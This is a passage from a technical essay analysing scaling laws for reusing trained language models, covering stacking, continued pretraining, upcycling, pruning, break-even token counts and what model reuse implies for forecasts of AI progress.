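| Second-stage tokens | Loss with a D1 of 9 billion | Loss with a D1 of 74 billion | Lead of the longer-trained base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 185 billion | 2.1823 | 2.1764 | 0.0060 |
| 221 billion | 2.1780 | 2.1728 | 0.0052 |
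| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

The lead roughly halved, as expected from the law, but the longer-trained base was still ahead at the end. A straight line through the four leads, plotted against log D2, would reach zero at around 460 billion tokens. I wouldn't rely much on this estimate, since the leads are only a few times the random error in a single loss.

They also grew a much smaller model from 15 to 30 million parameters and trained it on up to 28 billion tokens. After 9 billion second-stage tokens, loss was lower for the model from the shortest base run than for the one from the longest (3.0700 against 3.0739), as it would be after a crossing. After 28 billion tokens, the model from the longest run was ahead again by 0.002, with an estimated error of 0.006. Liew and Kato conclude that they have no clear evidence of a crossing.

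The law must fail at some point in any case, because at a D1 of about 10¹⁷ tokens the exponent on D2 would turn negative and more training would raise the loss. Liew and Kato suggest replacing D1 with a quantity that levels off at some maximum, which avoids this problem but adds a constant that they can't determine from their data.

### A better model from a smaller gain

The absence of a crossing also explains how the law can be consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues. In their comparison at equal extra compute, the model grown after 8,000 steps gained 6.4 points of accuracy during the second stage. The model grown after 96,000 steps gained 2.3 points, but it started so far ahead that it still finished 6.4 points higher than the first.

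Each second stage used 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 50 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion active parameters. At that length, Liew and Kato's stacking coefficients predict that a first stage twelve times as long lowers the final token term by about 3%, even though it flattens the second-stage loss curve. The coefficients come from dense models and predict loss, so we shouldn't expect them to match the accuracy figures, but the longer first stage gives the better result in both cases.

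The claim that overtrained models benefit less from reuse is about the improvement during the second stage. A developer choosing between two free checkpoints cares about the final loss, which is usually lower for the longer-trained checkpoint in the range tested so far. The results of Wang and colleagues also don't establish saturation in the stronger sense, because even a perfect continuation of the first run would show smaller gains from a better start.

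### Other data, other laws

Some independent support for a falling exponent comes from Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, who moved models from English and Arabic to French. Their models had up to 8.1 billion parameters. They measured the first stage in tokens per parameter, P, and let it act in two places. It could add a term F/P^η to the loss, and it could change the exponent on the French tokens to

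β·(1 − λ·P^ζ/(1 + P^ζ))

The fraction stays between 0 and 1, so the exponent levels off instead of falling without limit. They fitted the law to models with a P of 15 and 31 and predicted the French losses of models with a P of 279. The average error was 0.67% with both effects, 1.8% with only the exponent, 2.1% with only the added term, and 3.4% for a law that ignored P.

That is a long extrapolation from only two lengths of pretraining, so the result is impressive but may be partly luck. When Goffinet and colleagues added 20 measurements from small models with a P of 279, the three versions that use P had nearly equal errors, from 0.74% to 0.86%. For the original languages, English and Arabic, the best version depended on whether the researchers included such measurements.

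A law from Apple has no crossing at all. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, trained models on general web text and then on one of 16 clusters of the same text. In their law, the token term is

A/(D2^a + c·D1^b)

First-stage tokens act as a head start, discounted by c and b. As D2 grows, the head start matters less and the loss curves for different first-stage lengths merge, but more first-stage training never raises the loss. A model of limited size can't learn everything about one cluster from general text, so another term adds a loss that shrinks as the model or the second stage grows.

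The Apple law, fitted to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, predicted the losses of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012. Seto and colleagues also fitted Liew and Kato's law to their data and found that it predicted less well. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Apple law has 12 constants and Liew and Kato's has 7. The second-stage text was also part of the first-stage text, so training was more likely to continue smoothly than if it had switched from web pages to code.

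The Apple team used its law to choose the length of the first stage. Training one general model on D1 tokens and then 16 specialists on D2 tokens each takes D1 + 16·D2 tokens. As the total budget grew, the best D1 grew too, but its share of the budget fell. Extra general training helps all 16 models, while each specialist token helps only one but may help it more.

Long-context training gives a different answer again. In October 2026, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained models on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then continued with sequences eight times as long. They scored the models only on tokens that a reference model predicts much better when it can see distant text, which were 1.4% of the test tokens. The average loss on these tokens followed an additive law:

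L = A/N^α + B1/D1^β1 + B2/D2^β2 + C

Under the additive law, the gain from more long-context training (D2) doesn't depend on the length of the first stage (D1). Qiao and colleagues also tested several laws in which the variables interact. One raises the sum of the two token terms to a power k, which makes the gain from D2 depend on D1. When they predicted the losses of their largest model from smaller ones, this law had an average error of 1.6%, against 1.7% for the additive law. But with a constant learning rate, its error was 4.6%, against 0.7% for the additive law. A law with an interaction between model size (N) and D2 did worse than the additive law in every test.

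This does not refute Liew and Kato, whose own formula was not among those tested. The experiments also differ in ways that could hide saturation. In the main grid, the second stage was always at least 44% shorter than the first, and the learning rate continued from its final first-stage value instead of rising again. The second stage also taught a new skill. A model that has only seen short sequences has learned little about using distant text, so a longer first stage may leave nearly as much to gain. The additive law is also limited, because its fitted C is negative, which would eventually imply a negative loss.

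Taken at face value, these results suggest that the interaction depends on the task, the data and perhaps the restart. The flattening is well supported for stacking on web text, but it is much less certain whether it leads to a crossing.

### Why the second stage might flatten

Networks trained on a succession of tasks can gradually become worse at learning from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) measures it as a decline in how much a model can improve on new text within a fixed training budget. The study periodically tested GPT-style models on Vietnamese, which was not in their training sequence, and found evidence of plasticity loss even when the models trained on an unchanging multilingual mixture.

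Liew and Kato looked for a sign of this effect in the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the loss would change with each parameter. The gradient norm measures the overall size of these slopes. When 1-billion-parameter models switched to training on code, those with longer first stages had larger gradient norms. They suggest that long training leaves the parameters in a steep region of the loss, where further progress is difficult.

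The evidence for this is thin because it is only a correlation, and they didn't reduce the gradient norms to see whether saturation went away. Their runs already used gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. For stacking, they contradict themselves, reporting larger norms for overtrained models in a figure caption but norms that decrease with D1 in the accompanying text. Neither the size of the weights nor the jitter of the training curves showed a clear trend. The sharpest curvature of the loss rose roughly with D1 in the reuse experiments, but this was a preliminary estimate from 128 samples per setting.

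They offer a toy model of the logarithm too. Imagine that everything there is to learn forms a tree in which each branch splits into k smaller ones. A feature at depth d has a rank of about k^d when features are ordered from common to rare. If deeper features take more effort to find, a standard argument makes their probability fall as e^(−λd). In terms of rank, this is a power law with exponent

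α = λ/log k

A learner that has to see each feature once then has a loss that falls with roughly the same exponent. Liew and Kato assume that the first stage multiplies the number of branches by D1^δ, which gives

α_new = λ/(log k + δ·log D1) ≈ α − θ·log D1, where θ = λδ/(log k)²

The approximation has the logarithmic form they observed. But the result follows almost directly from their assumption about branches, which they have no measurements to support, and the approximation only works if δ·log D1 is small compared with log k. With the stacking coefficients, α is 0.119 and θ is 0.003, so at a D1 of 10 billion the ratio of δ·log D1 to log k is 0.58. The exact formula gives an exponent of 0.075, while the approximation gives 0.050. The toy model shows that saturation is possible in principle, but I don't think it explains why saturation happens in language models.

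### Overtrained models and fine-tuning

Liew and Kato's longer-trained base models kept their lead, but fine-tuning, which uses much smaller datasets, can reverse the order. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much training.

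They call this catastrophic overtraining, but it did not happen in every case. When they taught the same model to handle images, its image score kept improving with longer pretraining, although it forgot more of its other abilities. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but it may not have reached the turning point, since that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model.

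The published checkpoints all came from one run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and past some training length the extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped on some tasks but not on others.

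Their theory offers an intuitive reason, using a two-layer linear network that learns strong patterns before weak ones. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes σ² of loss, but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which adds 2dγ²·σ of loss, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. Learning a pattern of strength 1 removes 1 from the loss, and noise adds back 0.1. Learning a pattern of strength 0.05 removes only 0.0025, and noise adds back 0.005, so the loss ends up higher than if the network had never learned the pattern.

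Later work attributes more of the problem to the learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured sharpness, meaning how much a model's predictions change when noise is added to its weights, in checkpoints of five language models. Sharpness rose during training, which the study attributes to learning-rate decay. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a training method that seeks lower sharpness delayed catastrophic overtraining in 60-million-parameter models. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decays also let models learn a new task with less forgetting, even when they made the base model worse.

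The length of the first stage seems to matter even without the decay. Liew and Kato tested checkpoints from before the decay, which should show no saturation if decay were the whole cause. For code, the fitted α3 was 0.004 with or without the decay. For stacking, it was 0.017 with the decay and 0.009 without it, though the constants in these fits can trade off against one another.

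## Break-even token counts

A longer-trained base usually gives a better grown model, but a developer also has to decide whether to reuse the base at all. A model trained from scratch starts with a much higher loss, but its loss falls faster. The break-even token count, D_BE, is the number of training tokens at which the two loss curves meet, and we can solve for it if we have a fitted scaling law for each.

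### Setting the two laws equal

Take one base model and one final size. Suppose that the reused model and a new one would level off at the same loss after unlimited training, so that only their token terms differ. The new model's token term is A/D^α, and the reused model's is K/D^a, where both K and a are lower. Setting them equal gives

A/D^α = K/D^a

D_BE = (A/K)^(1/(α − a))

The two exponents are often close, which makes the power 1/(α − a) large. Liew and Kato's *From Acceleration to Saturation* reports roughly α = 0.092 for new models and a = 0.04 for stacked models, which gives a power of about 19. A 1% error in K then moves the break-even point by about 20%.

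Liew and Kato solved a version in which the base model's training grows with the budget. They take a base of N parameters, double it by stacking, and set D1 and D2 both equal to D_BE. The new model has 2N parameters and also trains on D_BE tokens:

L_scratch(2N, D_BE) = L_grown(N, D1 = D_BE, D2 = D_BE)

Both fits have the same floor, 0.041, so it cancels. With the other printed coefficients, the condition is

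10.383·D^(−0.092) + 10.085·(2N)^(−0.105) = 33.394·D^(−0.206 + 0.003·log D) + 22.471·N^(−0.173)

Since D also appears in an exponent, we have to solve this by trial. For a base of 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.358 for the new model and 1.353 for the grown one. At 15 trillion tokens, the new model is ahead, with 1.334 against 1.342. The curves cross at about 12 trillion. Liew and Kato summarize their solutions with the approximation

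D_BE ≈ 13·(N/10¹¹)^(−0.6 − 0.04·log(N/10¹¹)) trillion tokens

where log is the natural logarithm. N is the size before stacking, so what they call a 100-billion-parameter model has 200 billion parameters by the time it breaks even. The table compares the approximation with the usual 20 tokens for each parameter of the final model.

| Size before and after stacking | D_BE from the approximation | 20 tokens per final parameter |
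|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, 1 billion | 102 trillion | 20 billion |
| 10 billion, 20 billion | 42 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
| 100 billion, 200 billion | 13 trillion | 4 trillion |
| 1 trillion, 2 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 40 trillion |

The last two columns are equal for a base model of about 205 billion parameters, or 410 billion after stacking. For larger base models, the approximation predicts that training from scratch is better even at the compute-optimal token count. For small ones, it predicts that stacking is better at any budget used so far.

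These figures count only the compute spent after the base model was trained. At D_BE, reusing the base model therefore gives no advantage over training from scratch, even though training the base took as much compute as training the final-size model on D_BE/2 tokens. If total compute is counted, the reused model should be compared with a new model trained on 1.5 times as many tokens. With the same coefficients and a base of 100 billion parameters, the break-even point is then about 5.5 trillion tokens per stage instead of 12 trillion.

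### Testing the estimate

The largest base model behind these fits had about 1 billion parameters, so the figure of 13 trillion tokens is an extrapolation by a factor of 100 in size. It also has a more basic problem, which shows up when we use the printed coefficients to predict losses that Liew and Kato measured. These are for the model that grew from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters:

| D1 | D2 | Measured loss | Predicted with α3 = 0.003 | Predicted with α3 = 0.003267 | Predicted for a new model trained on D2 tokens |
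|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 148 billion | 2.200 | 1.987 | 2.200 | 2.155 |
| 74 billion | 148 billion | 2.191 | 1.962 | 2.191 | 2.155 |
| 9 billion | 258 billion | 2.166 | 1.952 | 2.165 | 2.106 |
| 74 billion | 258 billion | 2.162 | 1.932 | 2.161 | 2.106 |

With α3 = 0.003, the predictions are too low by more than 0.2 nats, while the law's typical error is a few thousandths. The cause is probably rounding, as with β in the Chinchilla paper. The law multiplies α3 by both log D1 and log D2, whose product here is about 640. Values of α3 that round to 0.003 give predictions from 1.63 to 2.43 for the second row. Changing α3 alone to 0.003267 brings all four predictions within about 0.001 of the measurements.

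The rounded value α3 = 0.003 reproduces the published break-even points quite well, giving 12 trillion tokens for the 100-billion-parameter base and 2.7 trillion for the 1-trillion-parameter base. Liew and Kato may well have used it to solve the equation. With 0.003267, the break-even point for the 0.5-billion-parameter base falls from about 80 trillion tokens to 54 billion. For the 100-billion-parameter base it falls to about 4 billion tokens, far too few to train a model of that size. The 1-trillion-parameter base has no break-even point, because the model trained from scratch is ahead at every budget.

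The estimate of 54 billion tokens is much more credible than the others because it lies within the range of the experiments. It also agrees with Liew and Kato's comparison at 1 billion parameters, in which the new model eventually overtook the stacked ones. Rounding in the new model's coefficients could shift its predicted losses by about 0.025, which would move the break-even point by a factor of about two. But even the highest predicted loss that rounding allows at 148 billion tokens, 2.18, is below both measured losses.

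At the larger sizes, the two fits also differ in how much of the loss comes from model size. For a final model of 1 billion parameters, the size term is 1.14 in the law for new models and 0.70 in the law for stacked ones. The token terms offset this difference within the range of the data, but they may not at 200 billion parameters.

These runs suggest that stacking stops beating training from scratch at around 50 tokens per final parameter, even ignoring the compute used to train the base model. For width growth, *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* also concludes that the advantage holds only up to a limited token budget. It fits a separate crossover for each base model and method without knowing D1, and recommends this as a guide for practitioners. Its models had 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on 10 to 30 tokens per parameter. In its small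 test networks, where dense tuning was feasible, the best losses of grown models and models trained from scratch also converged as the growth factor rose.

Other stacking experiments gave different results. Du and colleagues' longest run still showed a saving at about 1,700 tokens per parameter, and the fitted laws for InfiX-V1 gave a 20% saving even with the base model's compute included. D1 doesn't obviously explain the difference, because with α3 = 0.003267 the break-even point rises from about 30 billion tokens to 60 billion as D1 rises from 9 billion to 74 billion. Architecture, growth factor and tuning could all matter, and nobody has varied them together.

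For continued pretraining, Liew and Kato estimate a break-even point of 300 billion tokens of code for a model with 7 billion parameters and a D1 of 10 trillion tokens. With the printed α3 of 0.001, the laws never cross. They cross at about 400 billion tokens if α3 is 0.0015, the highest value that would round to 0.001. The estimate is therefore possible, but readers can't check it from the printed coefficients.

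### From a dense model to a mixture of experts

The idea of solving for a break-even point came from earlier work on upcycling, which turns a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of a dense model has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. The developer copies this block several times to create the experts and adds a small router with random weights, which chooses the experts for each token. All the experts are identical at first, so the model starts with exactly the dense model's output whichever experts the router chooses.

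Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and upcycled them. Most of their results are for eight experts with two active per token. This design has about 6.25 times as many parameters as the dense model and uses 1.75 times as many for each token. The losses followed the same kind of two-stage law as stacking:

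L = 16.3·D1^(−0.043)·D2^(−0.085 + 0.000798·log D1) + 8.53·N^(−0.112) + 0.165

Here N is the dense model's size. For mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch, they found

L = 32.0·D^(−0.161) + 7.05·N^(−0.080) + 0.165

For one design, dropping the interaction between D1 and D2 tripled the typical prediction error, from 0.0031 to 0.0095. Liew and colleagues suggest that a long first stage leaves the copied blocks close to good values, so little pushes the experts to become different from one another. Adding noise to the copies didn't help in their preliminary tests.

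They again set D1 = D2 = D_BE and obtained

D_BE ≈ 4·(N/10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04·log(N/10⁹)) billion tokens

which is about 25 billion tokens for a dense model with 100 million parameters, 4 billion for one with 1 billion, and 1.2 billion for one with 7 billion. These figures make upcycling look almost useless. But few people with a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint have one that stopped after a billion tokens.

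A more useful calculation holds D1 at its real value and solves for D2. For the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 74 billion tokens, the two laws predict equal loss at a little under 40 billion second-stage tokens, which is within the range of the experiments. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the size and first-stage length of Llama 2 7B, they predict equal loss at about 390 billion. The 390 billion figure is very uncertain because the two loss curves are nearly parallel there. The upcycling law missed held-out losses by about 0.015, and an error of that size could move the break-even point to 160 billion tokens or eliminate it.

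This sensitivity may help explain why earlier advice was inconsistent. In the case that matched the ideal, upcycling saved as many tokens as the dense model's first stage had used. In another, according to Liew and colleagues, the new model caught up after fewer tokens than that stage had used. A third group recommended upcycling whenever the new budget is less than twice the dense model's. If the exponents depend on D1, no fixed multiple of D1 can be right at every scale.

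For a developer without a dense model, Liew and colleagues' laws predict a lower loss from training either kind of model directly than from upcycling, even when the compute budget is divided optimally between the two stages. Upcycling also needs more second-stage tokens as models grow. For dense models trained on 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal D2 rises as N^1.8, so doubling the model size requires about 3.5 times as many.

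### Pruning a large model

Pruning also produces a small model, by removing parts of a larger one. Depth pruning removes whole layers, width pruning makes the layers narrower, and sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero. The damaged model then needs more training to recover.

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters in several ways, and retrained the pruned models. They also trained models of the same shapes from scratch. The table gives the loss on held-out web text for two of the pruning methods.

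| Tokens after pruning, or for the new model | New model with fewer layers | Depth-pruned | New model with narrower layers | Width-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 2.81 | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.47 |
| 50 billion | 2.64 | 2.54 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| 250 billion | 2.49 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.39 |
| 500 billion | 2.47 | 2.43 | 2.44 | 2.35 |

Under extra-compute accounting, neither method reached a break-even point by 500 billion tokens. The gap narrowed quickly at first, but not at all between 250 and 500 billion tokens.

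For their main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained each new model on 250 billion tokens, as many as the parent and the pruned model had used together. The new models had higher average accuracy than the depth-pruned model (66.2% against 64.4%) and the width-pruned one (67.5% against 66.3%). Three of the four sparse models still beat their new counterparts, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that only fine-grained pruning gives a model a benefit that more tokens can't replace. Their results don't fully support this, because two other methods that remove whole components, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, also beat the new models, by 1.4 and 0.6 points. The limited number of test questions alone gives these differences a standard error of about 0.6 points, and each setting had only one training run.

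Equal token counts also don't mean equal compute, because the parent model is larger. Training it on 200 billion tokens took as much compute as training a model of the final size on about 356 billion. Including the parent's training, the pruned model with 50 billion tokens of retraining therefore used 62% more compute than the new model it was compared with. Width pruning was clearly worse here, since the new model reached a slightly lower loss with less compute.

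With 250 billion tokens of retraining, the result seems to reverse. The total is then equivalent to about 606 billion tokens, and the width-pruned model's loss is 2.39. The new model's loss was still 2.44 after 500 billion tokens, and the last doubling of its training tokens had lowered it by only 0.02, so another 106 billion would hardly close the gap. This is likely because a 4.5-billion-parameter model is heavily overtrained by then, at more than 100 tokens per parameter. The parent was trained on 25 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio, so its training used compute more efficiently.

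A better parent model helped mainly when retraining was short. Xu and colleagues also pruned Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. After 50 billion tokens of retraining, the width-pruned Llama had a loss of 2.39, compared with 2.47 for the pruned version of their own parent model. After 500 billion tokens, both had a loss of 2.35.

The amount removed also matters. When depth pruning left only two of the 32 layers, the pruned model did no better than one trained from scratch after 50 billion tokens. At the same pruning ratio, width pruning still had an advantage of 0.23 nats. A sparsely pruned model with half its weights set to zero ran no faster than the full model on the team's hardware.

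### Deciding for one checkpoint and one budget

These results are too inconsistent to give a general threshold, but a developer with a particular checkpoint doesn't need one. D1 is fixed, so the two-stage law reduces to an ordinary power law in D2, which the developer can measure with a short trial without estimating α3.

Suppose a developer has downloaded a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, wants to stack it to 8 billion parameters, and can use 4.8 × 10²¹ operations. The trial losses below are invented, and the refitted Chinchilla law stands in for a law fitted to the developer's own data.

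1. **Decide whose compute counts.** The model was a free download, so only the second stage counts. If the developer had to train the base for this project, its compute would equal 1 trillion tokens at the final size. A new model given the compute of both stages would reach about 2.07, and the rest of the procedure would be unnecessary unless the grown model could beat that.

2. **Convert the budget to tokens.** At 8 billion parameters, 4.8 × 10²¹ operations pay for 100 billion tokens.

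3. **Predict the new model's loss.** The law gives 1.817 + 0.173 + 0.197 = 2.188. It is worth checking other sizes as well, but the best one, 6.2 billion parameters, improves this by less than 0.002.

4. **Run a trial of the reused model.** The developer stacks the model, trains it at a constant learning rate, and branches off a full decay after 2.5, 5 and 10 billion tokens. The losses are 2.235, 2.213 and 2.193. Subtracting the floor and the size term, 1.990 in total, leaves a token term that falls by 9% with each doubling. At 100 billion tokens it would be 0.148, for a loss of 2.138.

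5. **Solve for the break-even point.** A 9% fall per doubling corresponds to an exponent of 0.136, so

   D_BE = 100 billion × (0.197/0.148)^(1/(0.366 − 0.136)) ≈ 350 billion tokens

   If the true fall were 8% or 10%, the answer would be about 280 or 460 billion.

6. **Compare it with the budget.** At 100 billion tokens, the developer should reuse the model. A new one would need about 220 billion tokens to reach the same loss, so reuse saves 55% of the compute. The main trial run isn't wasted either, because it can simply continue. With 1 trillion tokens, a new model would be the better choice, at 2.076 against 2.099. Between 280 and 460 billion, the predicted losses differ by less than 0.01, and the developer could reasonably choose whichever is easier.

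The weakest assumption, in step 4, is that the grown model and the new one have the same limiting loss. A developer planning a long run should therefore extend the trial and check whether the loss still follows the prediction. The same steps work for upcycling and pruning if the new model has the same design as the final one. For continued pretraining on new data, the developer should measure both models on the new text, and also on the old text if the model must keep its earlier abilities.

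## What reuse means for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress often start from the growth of training budgets. But if developers build each new model from the previous one, the new model also benefits from compute they spent years earlier, and AI could improve faster than growth in budgets alone would imply. Matthew Barnett, who also measured the transfer gap, estimated this effect for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He concluded in *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) that it would be modest.

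### Adding up old compute

Barnett works with adjusted compute, A, the compute a developer would need to reach the same performance by training from scratch. It is the same idea as from-scratch equivalent tokens, measured in operations. If C_n is the compute of the nth training run, then

A_n = C_n + α·A_(n−1)

Here α is the reuse efficiency, the share of the previous model's adjusted compute that carries over. It is unrelated to the exponent α in the joint loss law. In the earlier hypothetical example, a base model whose training took as much compute as 250 billion new tokens replaced 150 billion tokens of new training, so α was 0.6.

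Let r be the factor by which compute grows from one model to the next. With r = 5 and a first run of one unit, the model gives:

| Model | New compute | Adjusted compute, α = 0.5 | Adjusted compute, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Third | 25 | 27.8 | 31 |
| Fourth | 125 | 138.9 | 156 |

To find the long-run benefit, divide the equation by C_n and write m for the ratio A/C. Since C_(n−1) is C_n/r,

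m_n = 1 + (α/r)·m_(n−1)

The ratio stops changing when m_n and m_(n−1) are equal, which gives

m = r/(r − α)

Even perfect reuse (α = 1) can't raise effective compute above r/(r − 1) times the latest run's compute, where r is the factor by which compute grows from one model to the next. Barnett assumed one new model a year and compute growth of 4.2 times a year, which gives a maximum of 4.2/3.2, or about 1.3. The gain is small because, at that growth rate, all the earlier runs together used less than a third as much compute as the latest one.

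Once m is constant, adjusted compute grows by the factor r each year, as the budgets do. Reuse then brings each level of performance forward by a fixed log m/log r years but doesn't make later progress any faster.

### Slower growth makes reuse matter more

Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This growth rate lowers the ceiling to 1.25, or to between 1.2 and 1.33 across the interval.

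Other measures of compute are growing more slowly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by Josh You, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows by a factor of 3 a year. Spending is only a stand-in for compute, but this figure shows how the result depends on the growth rate.

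| Growth measured | Factor per year | Ceiling on m | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5 | 1.25 | 1.7 months |
| Compute spending at Anthropic | 4 | 1.33 | 2.5 months |
| Compute spending at OpenAI | 3 | 1.5 | 4.4 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 | 1.67 | 6.7 months |
| Hardware efficiency at constant spending | 1.3 | 4.3 | 5.6 years |

The last row uses Barnett's figure for improvements in hardware alone. (His own table gives a ceiling of 4.1, probably from a less rounded growth rate.) The ceiling in this row also takes longer to reach. A developer starting with no earlier models would have a multiplier of 2.4 after three generations and 3.2 after five.

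Reuse could therefore soften a slowdown. Suppose a developer has been reusing models perfectly while its compute budget grew 5-fold with each new model, and growth then drops to 1.3-fold. The multiplier rises from 1.25 to 1.96 with the next model, so adjusted compute roughly doubles even though the budget grows by only 30%. Adjusted compute then grows by 66% with the model after that. A forecast based only on new budgets would miss this extra growth, although perfect reuse is a generous assumption.

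Releasing models more often doesn't increase the maximum gain from reuse relative to a year's compute, because perfect reuse just adds up all the compute a developer has ever spent on the line of models, however many runs it is divided into. The factor r applies to each generation, so with two models a year and 5-fold yearly growth, r is √5, or 2.24, and the ceiling rises from 1.25 to 1.81 times the compute of a single run. But the later run gets only 69% of the year's compute, and 0.69 × 1.81 is 1.25, the same as with one model a year.

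### New recipes and old weights

The calculations so far count old and new compute equally. But a fitted scaling law describes one training recipe, with a particular architecture, dataset and optimizer, and a better recipe has different constants. If a new recipe lowers B in the refitted Chinchilla law by 10%, for example, a model of the same size needs only 75% as many tokens to reach the same loss (0.9^(1/0.3658) ≈ 0.75). A checkpoint trained on 1.4 trillion tokens under the old recipe then has the same loss as one trained on 1.05 trillion under the new recipe.

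Developers can measure such gains by comparing a new model with last year's scaling curve. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new methods are about 3 times as efficient. But some improvements help more at larger scale. With only 10²⁵ operations, the new methods match what the old ones would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. An old checkpoint usually comes from a smaller run than the one a developer is planning, so the gain at the smaller scale is the right one for discounting the checkpoint.

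Barnett suggests two ways to include algorithmic progress in his formula, and they turn out to be equivalent. If methods become g times as efficient with each generation, an otherwise perfect reuse efficiency falls to 1/g, and the multiplier becomes

r/(r − 1/g) = rg/(rg − 1)

Leaving α at 1 and replacing r with rg, the growth of effective compute, gives the same result. Barnett's figures imply a g of about 2.5 a year. With r = 5, the ceiling falls to 12.5/11.5, or 1.09.

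This model best describes what Barnett calls kickstarting, where a new model learns from an older one's outputs and can have any architecture. In the work that introduced the method for reinforcement learning, students reached a baseline in as little as a tenth of the usual number of training steps. He has a second model for reusing the weights themselves, which carry the old architecture with them. The new model then gets only a fraction β of the benefit of current methods:

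A_n = β·P_n·C_n + A_(n−1)

P_n is the efficiency of current methods, and it grows by g each generation. A new model would have an adjusted compute of P_n·C_n, and the long-run ratio between the two is

β·rg/(rg − 1)

Reusing weights is worthwhile only if β > 1 − 1/(rg), where β is the share of the benefit of current methods that the developer keeps. With rg at 12.5, the developer must keep more than 92%. If it keeps only 80%, the reused model ends up with 13% less adjusted compute than a new one. Barnett therefore expected developers to reuse weights for a few generations at most.

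The conclusion seems reasonable for a long chain of models, but the equation is crude. Since β multiplies all of the new compute, it penalizes reuse even when methods haven't changed. It also stays constant, although a ten-year-old architecture would surely be a bigger handicap than a one-year-old one. The handicap also depends heavily on the kind of improvement. A developer can apply better data or a better learning-rate schedule to old weights immediately. Changing from a dense model to a mixture of experts is harder, but upcycling makes it possible, and the upcycled model has an advantage until a new mixture-of-experts model catches up.

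### What reuse efficiency has been in practice

Barnett had no measurements of α for language models and called for better estimates. Later experiments allow some rough estimates. Each is the compute a new model would need to reach the reused model's loss, minus the second-stage compute, all divided by the compute used to train the base model.

| Experiment | Result | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, stacking to 7 billion parameters | Base training worth 2.5 billion tokens replaced about 108 billion | 43 |
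| InfiX-V1's growth experiments | 20% less total compute | Above 1 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, German with 25% replay | Same average loss as retraining on everything | About 1 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 9.6 billion parameters, SlimPajama | Average loss 0.02 higher than retraining | About 0.2 |
| Liew and Kato, stacking to 1 billion parameters, 148 billion second-stage tokens | New model predicted to have a lower loss | Below 0 |

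The fourth figure is especially uncertain. It depends on using the refitted Chinchilla law, which describes different data, to convert a loss gap of 0.02 into 230 billion tokens. By that conversion, the base model's 300 billion tokens replaced only about 70 billion. With no gap, α would have been 1, so a small error in the loss would change α greatly.

The first figure can't go into Barnett's formula, because an α of 43 would make adjusted compute grow at least 43-fold with every model, which is absurd. One problem is that Du and colleagues' learning rates hadn't finished decaying. A more basic one is that Barnett's α is about reusing last year's finished model, whereas Du and colleagues briefly trained a small base model in order to grow it, so training it took very little compute compared with the second stage. Their method is a better way to conduct a single training run. Like any other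 improvement in method, it would lower the compute needed for each model once, so it belongs in g.

When a new training run starts from an old model, the benefit depends mainly on how long the new run lasts. Barnett's equation treats the old model as contributing the same amount of compute regardless of the new run's length. In Liew and Kato's stacking experiments, the old model's contribution shrank and eventually became negative as second-stage tokens increased. Similarly, distillation loses its advantage over ordinary training above a certain amount of compute. A fixed α therefore overstates the benefit for long runs and can understate it for short ones.

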